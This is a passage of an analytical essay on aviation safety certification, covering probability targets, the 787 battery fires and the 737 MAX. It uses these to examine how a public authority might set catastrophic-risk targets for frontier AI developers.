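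Suppose that on one landing in 1,000 the network's guidance is so wrong that following it would destroy the aeroplane. Because the danger exists only during landing, the FAA's correction for a single phase of flight applies, and the probability per landing counts as the probability per hour. The network alone would then have a catastrophic failure probability of 10⁻³ per hour, a million times the limit.

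The designers therefore add a monitor made of conventional hardware and software. It compares the network's guidance with the aeroplane's satellite position, its height above the ground and a stored map of the runway. If they disagree by more than a set tolerance, the monitor disconnects the guidance and the aeroplane climbs away. To meet the limit, the chance that dangerous guidance gets past the monitor can be no more than:

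10⁻⁹ ÷ 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶

If the monitor fails silently at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and tests itself before each flight, the chance that it has failed by the end of a 2.5-hour flight is 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. That is too high, so the designers add a second, independent monitor that can also disconnect the guidance.

| Arrangement | Chance that dangerous guidance gets through | Probability of catastrophe per landing |
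|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 1 | 10⁻³ |
| One monitor, counting only its hardware failures | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Two independent monitors, counting only their hardware failures | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Two working monitors that both overlook one dangerous error in 10,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁷ |

With two monitors, hardware failures become negligible, and the risk depends almost entirely on whether working monitors detect a dangerous error. In the last row they miss very few, but the system is still a hundred times over the limit. The designers would have to set the tolerance so tight that any error within it is harmless. For a landing, this is mostly a problem of geometry and the accuracy of satellite positions, which engineers know how to analyse.

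The arrangement also makes the claim about the network testable. About 3,000 representative landings without a dangerous error would support a rate of 10⁻³ per landing with 95 per cent confidence, while a rate of 10⁻⁹ would require about three billion. In one respect, a trained network suits the numerical method better than ordinary software does, because developers can measure its error rate. The measured rate applies only while landings in service resemble those in the test.

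This test should count landings rather than images. A camera taking ten images a second would take 1,200 during a two-minute approach, and a network that was right on 99.9 per cent of them would get about one wrong. Its errors would probably come in runs, because each image looks almost exactly like the one before. If they were independent, the chance of it getting any ten given images in a row wrong would be only 10⁻³⁰. A second network trained on the same images would make a poor monitor because its errors would tend to coincide with the first network's, as those of the separately written programs did in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

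Safety here depends mainly on the monitors, while the network's accuracy determines whether the system is useful. If the network made one error in 1,000, an airline would occasionally have to abandon an approach. If it made one in ten, the monitors might still prevent accidents, but no airline would want the system.

A pilot can act as the monitor, as in Daedalean's Level 1A system, but is harder to rely on. If pilots overlooked one dangerous error in a hundred, they would miss dangerous errors at a rate of 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵ per landing, ten thousand times the limit for a catastrophe. EASA warns that people may trust an AI system too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. Low sun could also dazzle the pilot and the camera at the same time.

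The network's wrong answers do not clearly fit the FAA's distinction between errors and failures. Under the SAE and EUROCAE draft, a deployed model counts as software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified, but the draft also bases safety on performance thresholds and accepted errors. A qualified model can therefore give wrong answers at the accepted rate and still count as correct, like a sensor accurate to within a few metres. If authorities take that view, a design with one monitor would also conflict with the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, because a wrong answer would be normal behaviour and the monitor's breakdown would be the only failure in the sequence.

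### What the first standard would leave out

The draft covers only supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer, and only models that stay frozen once in use. A network that kept learning in flight would soon differ from the one the developer verified. To correct a frozen model, the manufacturer has to retrain it and repeat the assurance work. The committee has left reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for a second issue. The first issue also excludes information security and human factors, although the committee has set up subgroups for both.

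Applicants also cannot use the draft if the safety assessment calls for an item level above C, or the equivalent for air traffic systems. The committee justifies this limit as protection against "novelty uncertainties", which is a judgement rather than a calculation.

The ceiling applies to the item, so learned components might still be allowed in systems whose failure would be catastrophic. The landing system might qualify with a Level C network and Level A monitors under ARP4754's relief for redundant channels, because a wrong answer would usually lead to an abandoned approach. A network that had to spot a vehicle on the runway might not qualify, because satellite positions and a stored map would not show the vehicle. If no conventional equipment can check the network's answer, nothing limits the effect of an error, and the draft offers no way to certify the network for a catastrophic failure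 condition.

EASA's concept papers have a wider scope. The proposed third issue, published in June 2026, adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from stored knowledge), and systems that operate with the human remote or absent. According to mefby, EASA would also allow large language models under strict limits on how critical their function is, but the paper covers only AI built for specific jobs, and EASA says nobody can currently certify artificial general intelligence.

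### Who is writing the method

RTCA and EUROCAE wrote the objectives for conventional software and regulators accepted them, but EASA itself wrote much of the method for machine learning while the standards committee was still drafting. EASA released its first concept paper for comment in 2021 and published the second in March 2024. Industry took part from the start. Thales, a French avionics supplier, approached EASA in November 2018 about a cockpit with an AI assistant, and EASA drew on Daedalean's work in the 2021 paper, according to Aviation Today (2021).

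The concept papers are not binding, but EASA has begun to turn them into rules. The European Union's AI Act, a general law that entered into force in August 2024, requires aviation rules to take account of its provisions for high-risk systems, including those on human oversight. In response, EASA published NPA 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. It proposes detailed specifications for the trustworthiness of AI systems that assist people or cooperate with them. EASA expects the specifications to "maintain the current level of safety". Comments closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had yet to publish its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general specifications to particular parts of aviation.

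The standard that would supply an agreed method is late. SAE's first ballot, which ended in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee planned to hold a second ballot in March 2026 and publish the standard in June, while EUROCAE had listed a target of 31 December 2026. As of early October 2026, the document still appears to be a draft.

The FAA has moved more slowly towards rules. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, contains principles and plans. Unmanned Airspace's *FAA’s initial roadmap for AI safety assurance* reports that the agency acknowledged the industry had no method for assuring the safety of AI. The FAA wants to work through existing aviation processes. Urban Air Mobility News reported that the agency would take a direct part in AI projects because they are novel, and that it planned a policy statement telling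 applicants to disclose their use of AI and discuss certification early. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a research project that ran from 2021 to 2024, still finds it unclear how to certify such systems with confidence.

EASA may also change how much assurance it demands. By mefby's account, the proposed third issue would let an applicant develop a component to one assurance level lower than usual if it could show that the AI made operations safer overall. The reduction would not be available for the most catastrophic failure conditions, and an EASA board would decide each case. The argument for this is reasonable, since a landing aid that prevents more accidents than it causes does no good until it is approved. But the applicant would have to estimate the accidents prevented before the system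 had much service history, and would use that estimate to justify less checking.

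## What accidents and service records show about the targets

Once an aeroplane type has flown for some years, analysts can compare its safety assessment with its service record. Airliners fly so many hours that even rare failures occur in the world fleet, though usually too few times to test a claim of one in a billion.

### Fatal accidents and their causes

Boeing has published a count of large-jet accidents every year since 1969. The latest edition, *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), covers commercial jets above about 27 tonnes, except those built in China or the former Soviet Union. From 2016 to 2025 these jets had 306 accidents. Thirty-one were fatal, killing 1,115 people on board and 66 others.

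Accident rates are usually given per departure because the danger is greatest near the ground. Landing takes about 1 per cent of flight time but accounts for 35 per cent of fatal accidents. Boeing's regional rates imply about 285 million departures over the ten years, or one fatal accident in roughly nine million flights. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, gives one in 5.6 million for 2021 to 2025, but its figure includes turboprops.

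A comparison with the target needs flight hours. The average flight in 2025 lasted 2.4 hours. If that held for the whole decade, the jets flew about 670 million hours:

31 ÷ (6.7 × 10⁸ hours) ≈ 4.6 × 10⁻⁸ fatal accidents per flight hour

This is about a twentieth of the rate British regulators started from in the Concorde era. Adding up Boeing's regional tables shows the causes.

| Principal category | Fatal accidents, 2016–2025 |
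|---|---|
| Leaving the runway, missing it or touching down abnormally | 6 |
| Loss of control in flight | 6 |
| Failure of a system or component other than the engines | 3 |
| Aircraft, vehicle or person wrongly on the runway | 3 |
| Engine failure | 2 |
| Ground handling | 2 |
| Nine other categories | 1 each |

Systems other than engines therefore caused about 10 per cent of the fatal accidents, the same share the British regulators assumed. When engines are included, the share is 16 per cent.

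These percentages rest on very few accidents, and each accident has only one principal category. The tables list the 2019 crash of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX as a system failure. They show no system failures among Asian and Pacific airlines, so the 2018 Lion Air crash, which involved the same faulty function, must be in another category, probably loss of control. Boeing left out the Air India 787 that crashed in June 2025 because the cause was still officially undetermined. If the Lion Air and Air India crashes both counted as system failures, the share would rise to five in 32. The system failure category is also wider than section 25.1309, since it can include broken parts that other rules cover.

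### What the totals can confirm

The British regulators allowed 10⁻⁷ catastrophes per flight hour from all of an aeroplane's systems combined. At that rate, the world fleet would have had about 67 catastrophes in 670 million flight hours. It had three by Boeing's count, or six with the engine failures and the Lion Air crash. Both counts are less than a tenth of what the regulators allowed.

The same record says much less about the limit of 10⁻⁹ for each failure condition. Showing that limit with 95 per cent confidence takes about three billion hours without a failure, and the jets in Boeing's summary have flown 1.97 billion hours since 1959. Even if they had all shared one elevator system, and it had never failed, the evidence would support only this:

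3 ÷ (1.97 × 10⁹ hours) ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

A single aircraft type has far fewer hours. Suppose a failure condition has a probability of 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, ten times the limit, on a type that flies 20 million hours. There is an 82 per cent chance that it never happens, in which case the assessment will look correct.

A wrong assessment is easier to expose when the failure comes early. Boeing has had two such cases since 2013.

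### The 787 battery

On 7 January 2013, a mechanic in Boston found smoke and flames coming from a battery in a parked Japan Airlines 787. No passengers were aboard, and the only injury was a firefighter's minor burn. Nine days later, another 787 made an emergency landing at Takamatsu in Japan after its main battery, which was the same model, overheated.

According to the NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), Boeing had predicted that a cell would vent, releasing gas or smoke, about once in ten million flight hours. The fleet had flown fewer than 52,000 hours when the second battery failed. The prediction implied:

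52,000 hours × 10⁻⁷ per hour = 0.0052 events

If the predicted rate had been right, the chance of two or more events by then would have been about 1 in 74,000. The observed rate was nearly 400 times the predicted one. JTSB (2014), the Japanese accident investigator, later counted three events in under 250,000 hours, still about 120 times the predicted rate.

GS Yuasa, the Japanese company that made the battery, based the predicted rate on about 14,000 similar cells in industrial use, none of which had failed. The arithmetic could well have been sound. Three years of continuous use per cell (an invented figure) would total about 370 million cell-hours, enough to support a rate of roughly 6.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for an eight-cell battery. The NTSB accepted that the method followed industry practice, but it found no documented comparison of how the industrial and aircraft cells would be used, or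 of their environments. Industrial cells do not go through repeated changes of altitude, for instance. At the factory, investigators also saw wrinkles in the cell windings and stray debris, either of which can cause a short circuit. The inspection process could not reliably detect these defects.

Boeing also wrongly assumed that a short circuit inside a cell would make only that cell vent. It classed venting with fire as catastrophic and venting without fire as hazardous. It believed that only overcharging could cause a fire, and designed protections to make overcharging extremely improbable.

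The main support for this was one test in November 2006, in which GS Yuasa drove a nail into a cell of a preproduction battery. The neighbouring cells grew hotter but did not vent. The battery lacked the ground wire it would have on the aeroplane, and the test took place at a typical temperature for the equipment bay, well below the battery's maximum of 70°C. When Japanese investigators later repeated the test on three batteries, overheating spread between cells in the two with a ground wire but not in the one without. The NTSB found that overheating spread to every cell even without the wire if the battery was at its maximum temperature. Adding the ground wire or testing at 70°C could therefore have changed the 2006 result.

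In March 2006, the FAA had already noted that lithium-ion batteries were significantly more prone than older types to thermal runaway, a self-sustaining rise in temperature and pressure. One of its nine special conditions for the 787 required a design that precluded this. A development battery caught fire in the same month as the nail test, and another vented in July 2009. The companies redesigned the battery after both events, mainly to prevent faulty charging and discharging. Boeing's specification still had no requirement for how the battery should behave with one cell in thermal runaway, so nobody planned a certification test of that behavior.

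The main failures in this case were in the inputs and the oversight, not the target. The draft FAA guidance that Boeing used told applicants to justify their assumptions and add caution where they could not, and ARP4754 gave similar advice. The NTSB found that Boeing's analysis did not appear consistent with the draft. Boeing's reviewers and the FAA's engineers both missed the discrepancy. The method also had a weakness, because a fault tree does not show when a branch is missing. The analysis gave no number for the risk that fire would spread from a short circuit, so a more accurate failure rate would not have revealed that risk.

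The FAA grounded the American 787s until Boeing changed the design. Boeing added insulation between the cells and put the battery in a steel enclosure that vents outside the aeroplane. Safety now depends much less on how often cells fail, because the aeroplane should survive the loss of the whole battery. A joint FAA and Boeing team concluded in 2014 that the 787 "was soundly designed" and met its intended level of safety. But the NTSB concluded that the Boston fire happened because Boeing had not designed for the worst effects of a short circuit and the FAA had not noticed.

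### The 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), a Lion Air flight crashed about twelve minutes after take-off on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed about six minutes after take-off on 10 March 2019. In both, false readings from one sensor measuring angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). This software pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface on the tail.

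Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS command in normal flight as a major failure condition. The ban on single failures does not apply to that class, so Boeing could let MCAS depend on one sensor without asking for an exception.

The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the unwanted movement and correct it within seconds. According to an international review quoted in Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019), an article on a commentator's site, pilots of earlier Boeing aeroplanes could stop a runaway stabiliser just by moving the control column. On the MAX, MCAS overrode this column cutout, so the pilot also had to apply electric trim within the same three seconds. The article argues that the rating should have been "hazardous", which would have lowered the allowed probability a hundredfold.

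The false sensor reading also set off other warnings. Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but did not simulate the faulty sensor or the alerts it caused. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) criticised Boeing for not adequately considering how several simultaneous alerts would affect the crew. AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design Says NTSB* (2019) quotes Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, as saying that "the crews did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed".

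An analysis that assumes crews succeed can leave out most of the risk, as with the standby elevator channel that a pilot has to switch on. If the sensor gave a dangerous false reading once in 100,000 hours and crews failed to recover one time in a hundred (both figures are invented), crashes would occur at a hundred times the limit.

Boeing also changed MCAS during development. It first designed the system for high-speed manoeuvres, with authority to move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. After flight tests, it extended MCAS to lower speeds and allowed up to 2.5 degrees per activation, but kept the major rating. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* reports that Boeing's description of the system to the FAA lacked full details of when it would activate and how far it could push the nose down. MCAS could also activate repeatedly,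 which the FAA (2021) listed as the second safety issue for the redesign to address, after the use of a single sensor.

In an assessment dated 3 December 2018, five weeks after the first MAX crash, the FAA predicted about fifteen more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if the aeroplane was left unchanged. A slide based on the assessment appears in the hearing record of the U.S. House of Representatives. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came three months later.

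Applying the target would have exposed the problem if Boeing had chosen the right severity class. The analysis relied on a wrong assumption about how pilots would respond, and oversight of the changes also failed. The FAA's guidance contributed too. As the NTSB pointed out, the FAA let applicants make such assumptions without clear direction on how to account for multiple alerts.

Boeing's redesign compares two sensors and limits MCAS to one activation per event. Some authorities examined more than MCAS. The *B737 MAX Return to Service Report*, written for an authority outside the United States, describes how its investigators soon widened their work to the entire flight control system.

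### Who checks the assessment

American law allows the FAA to delegate much of the work of determining whether a design complies with regulations. Since 2005 the FAA has had a programme for delegating to whole organisations, which Boeing joined in August 2009. Boeing employees known as authorised representatives review tests and analyses on the FAA's behalf and can approve some of them, but only the FAA can issue the type certificate.

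The FAA delegates review to the company's engineers because they know the design best and because it could not easily employ enough specialists to repeat their work. The danger is that the reviewers work for the company whose design they are judging. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, the international panel that examined the MAX certification, found "undue pressures" on Boeing's representatives, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA Boeing Max Certification Report* (2019). But the panel also said that, with adequate FAA involvement, "the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety", as quoted in AVweb's *Review Panel*. In the MAX programme, the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's work was adequate. DW reports that the panel also found the agency short of staff and expertise.

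The 787 case suggests that moving all the reviews back to the FAA would not be enough. Government engineers read the same battery assessment as Boeing's representatives and missed the same unstated assumption. A second review of the same incomplete document adds little, like a second elevator channel that shares a power supply with the first.

Checks on suppliers had a similar gap. Boeing had hired Thales to design the 787's power conversion system, and Thales had hired GS Yuasa to make the battery. Boeing left Thales to audit GS Yuasa. The FAA treated the battery as part of a redundant system, so its automated selection process did not select GS Yuasa, and the agency did not audit the factory before the fires.

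Outside reviewers are one remedy. In 2014 the NTSB recommended appointing panels of independent experts early in the certification of new technology. The FAA convened a technical advisory board of specialists in safety, systems and flight testing for the MCAS redesign, but only after both crashes.

### What the 2020 act and the 2024 rule changed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA approves the individual employees who work on its behalf, and the law forbids company managers to interfere with them. It also restricts how the FAA can delegate findings on critical design features until the agency has reviewed the assumptions about human behaviour behind them. The FAA carried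 out the act's instruction on pilot response times in its 2024 circular.

These changes address the MAX failures fairly directly, because an FAA engineer who had known about the larger stabiliser movement and the three-second assumption would have had good reason to question the "major" rating. But disclosure still depends on the manufacturer recognising that a detail matters, and documenting an assumed response time does not show that pilots can respond that quickly.

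The FAA cites four NTSB recommendations that its 2024 rule addresses. Two from 1999 concern rudder control and jammed flight controls, and one from 2002 concerns failures caused by wear. The fourth, from 2014, followed the 787 fires and led to the new circular's guidance on justifying assumptions.

Neither the new limits on latent failures nor the guidance on assumptions would clearly have prevented the two Boeing cases. The false sensor reading was an active failure, not a latent one, and no second failure was needed. The draft Boeing used for the 787 already contained similar advice on assumptions. Formal adoption gives the FAA's engineers firmer grounds for sending an assessment back, but they still have to notice what is missing from it.

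### Calculation or experience

John Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol, accepts in *Rational Accidents* (2024) that airliners are extraordinarily reliable, but not that calculation could have established this in advance. He argues that every test simplifies the real world, so engineers have to judge which differences matter, and some of their judgements will be wrong however careful they are. He calls the resulting crashes "rational accidents" because people had good reasons for believing what turned out to be false. The nail test is only partly an example, since the NTSB thought that Boeing and its suppliers could have recognised the test's limits.

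Downer argues that aviation's reliability comes mostly from experience. Manufacturers change their designs slowly and keep to a common basic layout. The fleet flies enough to reveal rare faults, investigators work out why aeroplanes crash, and the industry removes the causes. In his view, the confidence expressed in safety assessments comes from the service record of earlier aeroplanes. He concludes that an industry with few units in service and few accidents to study, such as nuclear power, cannot match aviation's reliability by copying its assessment methods.

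The early history supports him. The Flight Safety Foundation, using Boeing's data, puts the fatal accident rate at more than 35 per million departures in 1959 and less than five in 1969. That improvement came before the FAA brought probability into its system safety rule. All generations of the 737 except the last also fit his argument.

| 737 generation | Aeroplanes destroyed or written off | Per million departures |
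|---|---|---|
| -100 and -200 | 103 | 1.76 |
| -300 to -500 | 68 | 0.88 |
| -600 to -900 | 23 | 0.16 |
| MAX | 2 | 0.27 |

The table does not show how much of the improvement came from design, because pilot training, navigation and air traffic control also improved. The MAX figure also depends on only two events. Those events are still awkward for a simple version of the argument, because the MAX was a modification of a familiar aeroplane. Because the design had changed slowly, Boeing and the FAA had a reason to treat a new function as a small change. Downer could reply that MCAS was an innovation, and that pilots and engineers had no experience of how it failed.

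Defenders of structured assessment say that it finds faults before passengers are exposed to them. When engineers see on a drawing that two channels share a power supply and separate them, their success doesn't appear in accident statistics. Failed assessments become public through crashes and fires, but manufacturers have little reason to publish the mistakes they corrected in time. Testing during the 787's development did expose problems, including fires, but the companies drew too narrow a lesson from them.

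New technology has not always increased risk, either. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* credits much of the fall in accident rates to the technology in each new generation of aircraft, along with continuous small improvements. Airbus has an interest in saying so because it sells new aircraft, but Boeing's table lists several types that have never had a hull loss, including the A380 and the 717. If manufacturers could learn effectively only from accidents, each new type should have had some of its own. Downer would answer that most of the lessons used in these types came from older ones.

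The FAA defends its approach by saying that service experience has shown it to be acceptable. The international panel criticized the MAX certification but credited the FAA's process with a major role in an "exemplary safety record" (JATR, 2019). Both statements are compatible with Downer's account, because they rely on the same record that he attributes to learning. Regulators have used assessment and accident investigation together since 1970, and no comparable airline industry has used only one of them.

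The disagreement matters most for equipment that has no close predecessor in service. When Boeing chose rechargeable lithium-ion batteries for the 787, it was expected to be the first large airliner with such batteries permanently installed. Engineers had no airline experience to correct the borrowed failure rate, and within sixteen months of the first delivery the rate had proved wrong by a factor of several hundred.

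## Who could set a catastrophic-risk target for frontier AI

No public authority has yet decided how improbable an AI catastrophe must be. Frontier developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, mostly by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which they commit to stronger safeguards. Aviation's one-in-a-billion figure, by contrast, is a risk threshold, which limits how likely a harm of a given severity may be.

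The risk associated with a capability threshold can change even when the threshold doesn't. For example, a developer might promise extra safeguards for any model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. The probability that people die also depends on how many novices want to try, whether they can buy the materials, and how well hospitals respond. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung called capabilities an imperfect proxy for risk in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). They still advised companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because evaluators can measure what a model can do more reliably than they can estimate the resulting harm.

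### What laws and company policies fix today

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on the providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to meet them, much as an advisory circular does in aviation. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code, a developer estimates the probability and severity of each large-scale risk, but may express the result in words such as "moderate" or "critical". The developer then compares the risk with tiers it has defined itself. The tiers must be measurable and refer to model capabilities, and may also include risk estimates. At least one must be a tier the model has not reached. The developer must also allow a safety margin, explain why its tiers keep the overall risk acceptable, and hold back the model if the risk is not acceptable.

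Developers who sign the Code therefore choose their own level of acceptable risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that they must choose it in advance, so they can't loosen it just before a release. But two developers could comply with very different levels, as long as each could justify its choice.

American states have concentrated on disclosure. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their own framework and send the state summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. According to the official digest reproduced by CalMatters, the framework must describe the developer's approach to incorporating national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". A method like SAE's could enter the law as one of those standards or practices, but the law sets no target to test against.

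New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 follow the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois adds a yearly audit by an independent third party. The auditors check whether developers follow what the law firm Akerman calls "their stated protocols", so a developer that promised little could pass easily.

Legislators use the numbers in these laws to decide which companies have duties, much as regulators decide which aeroplanes count as transport category. The numbers do not limit how much risk a covered company may create. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that all three states cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and reserve some duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The European threshold is 10²⁵ operations.

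California went further towards organising the methods with SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026. The chaptered text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Applicants propose their own metrics and methods for assessing AI risk, and no developer has to hire one of these organizations. Under a 2025 version, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the attorney general would have judged whether a certifying body's plan "ensures acceptable mitigation of risk", and so would have had to decide what "acceptable" meant, at least case by case. Legislators dropped that test. California is therefore arranging for methods before it has a target, whereas the FAA set its target first.

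Company policies fill some of the gap. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) found capability thresholds in every policy it studied. OpenAI called its thresholds "risk thresholds" in 2023, although it defined them by what a model could do. Google DeepMind describes its "Critical Capability Levels" as levels at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored that wording zero for quantitative risk tolerance because it doesn't define "severe" or state a probability.

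The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published in July, urged Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. It also urged the company to reverse a change in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy that had weakened its commitments to pause development. Anthropic could weaken those commitments on its own authority because it wrote the policy, whereas an aircraft manufacturer that wanted to relax a limit would have to persuade the FAA.

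| Source | What it sets | Who chooses the acceptable level |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Capability tiers required; no probability limit | The developer, in advance and with reasons |
| California SB 53 | Neither; the developer publishes its own framework | The developer |
| New York RAISE Act | Neither; similar disclosure duties | The developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | Neither; disclosure plus a yearly audit | The developer; an auditor checks adherence |
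| California SB 813 | Neither; voluntary verification | No one; verifiers propose metrics and methods |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind policies | Capability thresholds | Each company |

### Proposals for a numeric limit

At an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies committed to setting thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, which they could define by capabilities, risk estimates or other factors. Shortly afterwards, Koessler and her co-authors proposed no figure but described the form one might take, such as a limit on how many percentage points an AI system may add to the likelihood that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

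The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has since suggested, as an example, a cap of 1 per cent existential risk per company per month, with third-party assessors estimating the risk, as Gan (2026) reports in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The group's worked example covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts eighteen months and carries a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe, an average of nearly 8 per cent a month, or about eight times the cap.

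By the standards of other industries, 1 per cent a month is extraordinarily high. One company at the cap for a year would have an 11 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. If ten companies were at the cap and their risks were independent, the chance that at least one did so would be:

1 − 0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 70 per cent

The AI Futures Project does not appear to expect its cap to make frontier AI safe in the ordinary sense. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) gives an example in which a regime of this kind lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 per cent to about 40 per cent. Three companies at the cap for seventeen months would produce almost exactly the lower figure, though the group may have reached it another way. All these inputs are the group's judgements, not measurements. The cap seems to reflect what the group thinks developers could achieve in an emergency, whereas the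 British regulators asked what level of risk people already tolerated.

Other proposals describe how to set a target but don't give a number. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) comes closest to aviation's division of work. Under its proposal, a public authority would set an acceptable failure rate for each category of high-risk AI, and standards bodies such as IEEE, ISO and EUROCAE would turn the rates into technical standards. According to the paper, no major jurisdiction has set such rates, and nearly all current AI standards prescribe processes instead of results.

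*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) would have the board of a single project building advanced AI set the target. It cites the example of American nuclear regulators, who require designers to show that a reactor would have a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Putting all development in one project would avoid dividing the allowed risk among competitors. But the paper accepts that developers cannot yet build a full safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses would probably be necessary.

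Economists have asked how much risk would be worth taking. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers the highest probability of human extinction that a benevolent planner would tolerate in return for faster growth. The acceptable risk rises with the expected benefits, so an authority using this approach would first have to agree on AI's likely benefits.

### The Concorde calculation with AI inputs

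An AI authority could set a target the way British regulators arrived at 10⁻⁹, by dividing up an accident rate, but it would have little data for the calculation.

The first input is the accident rate. Suppose the authority defines a catastrophe as an incident in which a frontier model contributes to at least 1,000 deaths, and that four years have passed without one (an invented period). As in testing software, the absence of failures supports only a weak claim:

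3 ÷ 4 years = 0.75 catastrophes per year, with 95 per cent confidence

Supporting a rate of 10⁻⁴ a year would take 30,000 years of observation. The authority would therefore have to choose the total directly, perhaps by looking at other industries. Koessler and her co-authors cite a survey in which acceptable probabilities for an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ a year. British authorities treated 10⁻⁴ as unacceptable for the transport of dangerous substances, while Swiss authorities set that threshold at 10⁻⁹ for fixed installations and tunnels. Precedent alone would leave the authority choosing between figures that differ by a factor of 100,000.

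For this example, suppose it chooses a total of 10⁻⁴ a year from all frontier AI. There are ten developers, and each identifies ten scenarios in which its models could cause the defined catastrophe. All three figures are invented. With equal shares, the limits are:

10⁻⁴ ÷ 10 developers = 10⁻⁵ per developer per year

10⁻⁵ ÷ 10 scenarios = 10⁻⁶ per scenario per developer per year

A developer could now check its estimate for one scenario against one limit without knowing its competitors' results, just as engineers can for a single aircraft system.

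| Input | What the British regulators had | What an AI authority would have |
|---|---|---|
| Total allowed | A severe accident rate of about one per million flight hours | No comparable record; a choice guided by other industries |
| Share due to the system | A rough estimate of 10 per cent | No agreed way to separate the model's part from the attacker's |
| Number of failure conditions | An assumed hundred | An assumed number of scenarios, with no complete list |
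| Number of developers | Not needed | A count that changes as companies enter and leave |
| Unit of exposure | A flight hour | A year, a model or a use, none of them settled |

#### The share due to AI

When an aircraft system fails, investigators can usually say whether the failure caused the crash. But if someone carries out a biological attack with a chatbot's help, the attacker and the chatbot may both have been necessary. Koessler and her co-authors therefore suggest that where AI adds to an existing risk, a limit should usually apply to the amount it adds.

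That increase depends on the starting point. Suppose the probability of such an attack is 1.0 × 10⁻³ a year without any AI models and 1.2 × 10⁻³ with all ten developers' models available. Together, the models add 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is twice the total allowed. But if each developer measures how much its own model adds when the other nine are available, the result may be close to zero, because an attacker could use a rival's model instead. All ten could truthfully report that they met their limits while the group exceeded the total.

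*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that developers compare their models with different baselines, including human performance, their own previous models and competitors' models. It warns that industry-wide risk could rise unnoticed if every developer measures only the latest small increase. An authority could prevent this by setting one baseline for all developers, such as the estimated risk with no frontier models.

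#### Developers and units

Aviation regulators never had to divide the limit among manufacturers because the same rate per flight hour applies to each of them, although total risk grows with traffic. A fixed yearly limit on total AI risk would have to be divided among developers, so an eleventh developer would need part of what the first ten already had. If the shares were equal, a company could also nearly double its allowance by splitting in two.

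The number of developers is uncertain. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter of the EU Code assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. The authority might prefer to count models, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If 200 models each had ten scenarios at 10⁻⁶, the total would be 2 × 10⁻³, twenty times the invented limit.

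A year may also be the wrong unit. Gan, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, separates the risk of having a model in use, which grows with time, from the risk of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. A developer that trained one such model every two years instead of every year would halve its yearly risk from training, but its risk for each new level of capability would be the same. The length of the period also matters, because developing a biological weapon may take several years. An assessment that counted only harm within twelve months of a release would leave out much of that risk.

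#### Missing and linked scenarios

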